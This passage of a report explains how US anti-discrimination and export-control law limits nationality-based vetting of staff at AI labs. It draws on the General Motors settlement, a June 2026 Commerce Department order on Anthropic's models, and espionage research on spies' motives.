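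### Birthplace, ancestry and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by national origin. It applies to most private employers with 15 or more employees, according to *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban, defines this discrimination to include treating people better or worse because of their country of origin, ethnicity or accent, or the ethnic background they seem to have (EEOC, 2025). An employer can therefore break the law even if it is wrong about someone's ancestry.

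An employer that runs security and background checks on all other applicants can run the same checks on Arab or Muslim applicants, but it can't single them out for stricter ones, according to the EEOC's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Security/Background Checks for Certain Religious or Ethnic Groups*. A lab that investigated all its foreign-born employees and none of the others would have trouble defending the practice.

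Title VII has a national security exception for jobs "subject to any requirement imposed in the interest of the national security", as quoted in FedManager's *Sixth Circuit Rules National Security Exemption Inapplicable to Rehabilitation Act*. The requirement must come from a federal statute or an executive order. A lab with a classified government contract can therefore require security clearances for people working on that contract. But a lab can't use the exception just because it has decided that its models matter to national security, even if it is right.

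EEOC staff (2004) wrote in an informal letter that Title VII doesn't ban citizenship requirements unless they have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. They added that another law does restrict such requirements, and that the Justice Department enforces it. The letter answered a courier company's question about a State Department demand that everyone who handled passports for it be a US citizen.

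That law is section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*. It bans discrimination in hiring, recruitment and firing based on national origin. It also bans discrimination based on citizenship status against "protected individuals", who are citizens, nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Workers on temporary visas can't use the citizenship part of the law, although Title VII still protects them from discrimination based on national origin.

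A general policy of hiring only citizens, which some investors seemed to want after the arrest at OpenAI, would shut out permanent residents and refugees. It would be illegal for most jobs, because employers can require citizenship only where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract does.

In November 2025 the EEOC published new material on bias against American workers, and its chair, Andrea Lucas, accused many employers of preferring foreign workers on visas. The law on national origin did not change that year, and the new documents "merely state an enforcement priority", according to *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025). A lab that favored foreign researchers because of their origin would be breaking the same law as one that avoided them.

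### What export rules do and don't permit

Export rules are the part of this law that employers most easily misread, because these rules do treat people differently by nationality. The State Department controls military technology, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"), and the employer may need a license first.

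But an employer needs no license for a "U.S. person", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. For export purposes, an engineer born in Shanghai who became an American has the same access as one born in Ohio. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the rules also contain no hiring requirements. An employer can't use them to justify limiting a job to citizens.

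Until at least September 2021, General Motors improperly required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource*. Permanent residents are U.S. persons, so they needed no export license, and the company did not need to see their passports. General Motors had also combined its export check with the form that every American employer uses to confirm that a new employee may work, which led it to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens.

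The company agreed to pay $365,000 and accept monitoring. It had not refused to hire non-citizens, so an employer can break the law just by requiring more paperwork from them. The law firm Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) reported that the department was still investigating other companies that had misread the export rules.

The department advises employers to check export status only for people whose jobs involve controlled technology, to tell them why, and to keep the check and its documents separate from the work-permission form. A lab that follows this advice can learn whether it needs a license for someone without asking where the person was born.

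### The Anthropic order of June 2026

For part of June 2026, a US government restriction divided one AI company's employees by nationality. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for all customers because it couldn't quickly block only foreign customers.

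The government was reportedly concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks, so the order is not evidence that anyone doubted the employees' loyalty. It applied to every foreign country, which put a British engineer in the same position as a Chinese one.

The requirement also didn't last. On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from it for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer needed a license (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

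The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

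A January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the newest AI export rule on November 15, which covers remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule's stated purpose is to stop people from using data centers in third countries to evade existing restrictions, so it has little to do with whom a lab hires.

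The June order shows that a lab may have to restrict some employees' access at short notice because of their nationality. But the lab should restrict access only while the order applies and only to the technology it covers. A license requirement for one model is not a reason for an employer to investigate its foreign staff.

### A trait or a fact about one person

A lab can act on facts specific to one person, such as an undisclosed paid post with a foreign state body or a threat to that person's mother, without assuming anything about other people from the same country. Being born abroad is not specific in this way, because millions of people share that trait.

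Officials deciding on government clearances weigh each person's foreign ties individually. Three of the 13 guidelines they use cover foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities, but officials must generally decide without regard to national origin.

Relatives abroad are the hard case because nearly every immigrant has them. A brother in Tehran is a fact about one employee, but a lab that treats relatives abroad as a warning sign will flag much the same people as one that screens by birthplace. The lab needs to know whether anyone is using the brother to put pressure on the employee. It can check itself by asking whether it would act on the same answer from an employee born in Ohio.

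| Question that mostly sorts people by origin | Question about conduct or circumstances | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Where were you born? | Do you have a paid post, a company or a research grant outside this job? | Everyone |
| Do you have family in China? | Has anyone threatened you or a relative, or asked you for confidential information? | Everyone |
| Are you a US citizen? | Are you a U.S. person under the export rules? | People whose jobs involve controlled technology |
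| How often do you go home? | Will you take company devices or files abroad? | Everyone who travels |

Not all of the questions in the first column are illegal to ask. But an employer that asks them may later have to show that it didn't use the answers to discriminate, and it would have learned little from them about who might steal.

### Measures that apply to everyone

Limiting access by role means that employees can open only the files their jobs require. The best argument for it is that spies often succeed before anyone stops them, so a lab that relies on catching them will often be too late. In Herbig's 2008 report, 84 percent of the people who began spying after 1990 passed information, and about 60 percent kept going for at least a year.

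Access limits also work whatever the thief's motive is. They need to cover contractors and office staff as well as researchers, since some spies without clearances relied on other people's access. These limits will slow research, because people who can't read each other's code will duplicate work and miss mistakes. Some engineers will still need the model weights to do their jobs, and for them the lab has to control copying instead.

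Native-born spies have increasingly had foreign business and professional ties, which supports requiring everyone to disclose outside work. A lab that asked only immigrants would miss these people. That requirement would also have applied to Linwei Ding, who founded a company in China while he worked at Google.

A disclosure form is useful even though a spy can leave it blank. If an employer later finds a position that an employee hid, it has a clear breach to act on and doesn't need to prove disloyalty.

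The main risk of asking about foreign ties is to honest researchers, who may have a dozen harmless affiliations and forget to list one. Prosecutors charged MIT professor Gang Chen over disclosures of this kind and later had to drop the case. A lab can reduce the risk by asking only about paid posts, ownership and formal commitments, and by letting people correct mistakes without penalty.

PERSEREC's data give only limited support for a confidential way to report approaches and threats. Before 1980, foreign intelligence services recruited some Americans by threatening their relatives abroad or through sexual blackmail, but Herbig found no later case in which coercion was the sole or primary motive. Most of the recent spies also volunteered, so they had no approach to report.

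The stronger case for a reporting line rests on people the database leaves out: foreign nationals, whom their own governments can threaten, and employees who refuse an approach. Such a line costs little to set up, but it is hard to get employees to trust it. They won't use it if they expect to lose their project or their visa. Yet the lab may have good reason to move someone under pressure away from its most valuable files. It could promise to keep the person's pay and position during the move, but it can't promise to protect a parent in another country and shouldn't imply that it can.

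Money trouble and grievance deserve at least as much attention as loyalty. Money remains about as common a motive as divided loyalties, roughly a third of spies had trouble with debt, and some acted mainly because they were disgruntled. Herbig found that 57 of the 173 people in her 2008 report (33 percent) had gone through a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the six to eight months before they tried to spy.

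That figure proves little without a comparison group. The idea that timely help would have prevented some of the spying is speculation, as Herbig says. But emergency loans, counseling and a fair way to appeal a demotion are worth having even if they don't prevent any spying.

Help can turn into surveillance. Most people who are in debt or angry with their boss never steal anything, and a company that treats complaints as a warning sign will hear fewer of them. At an AI lab, some of the complaints it no longer hears may be about the safety of its models.

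The evidence for asking some traditional vetting questions is weaker. Of the 37 recent spies in the 2008 report, public sources showed illegal drug use by one, alcohol abuse by 8 percent and a gambling addiction by none. Public sources miss many such problems, but these figures give a private employer little reason to ask about employees' drinking.

### What the companies say they do

AI companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. Anthropic hired 9 people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to figures Ma cites. OpenAI went from 9 hires in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. These numbers measure effort rather than security, since a company could hire many former intelligence officers and still leave its model weights easy to copy.

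The companies are also restricting access to parts of their buildings by role. According to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarizes, OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs monitoring its own staff. Its securities filing warns about false identities, so it is reasonable for the company to check that applicants are who they say they are, which is a fact about each individual. But it has to check everyone the same way and keep the check separate from the work-permission form, or it could repeat General Motors' mistake.

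The companies have not disclosed what they ask applicants, whether they ask about relatives abroad, or how many innocent employees their monitoring has flagged. So outsiders can't tell whether strict vetting means verifying every applicant's work history or scrutinizing applicants with Chinese names more closely.
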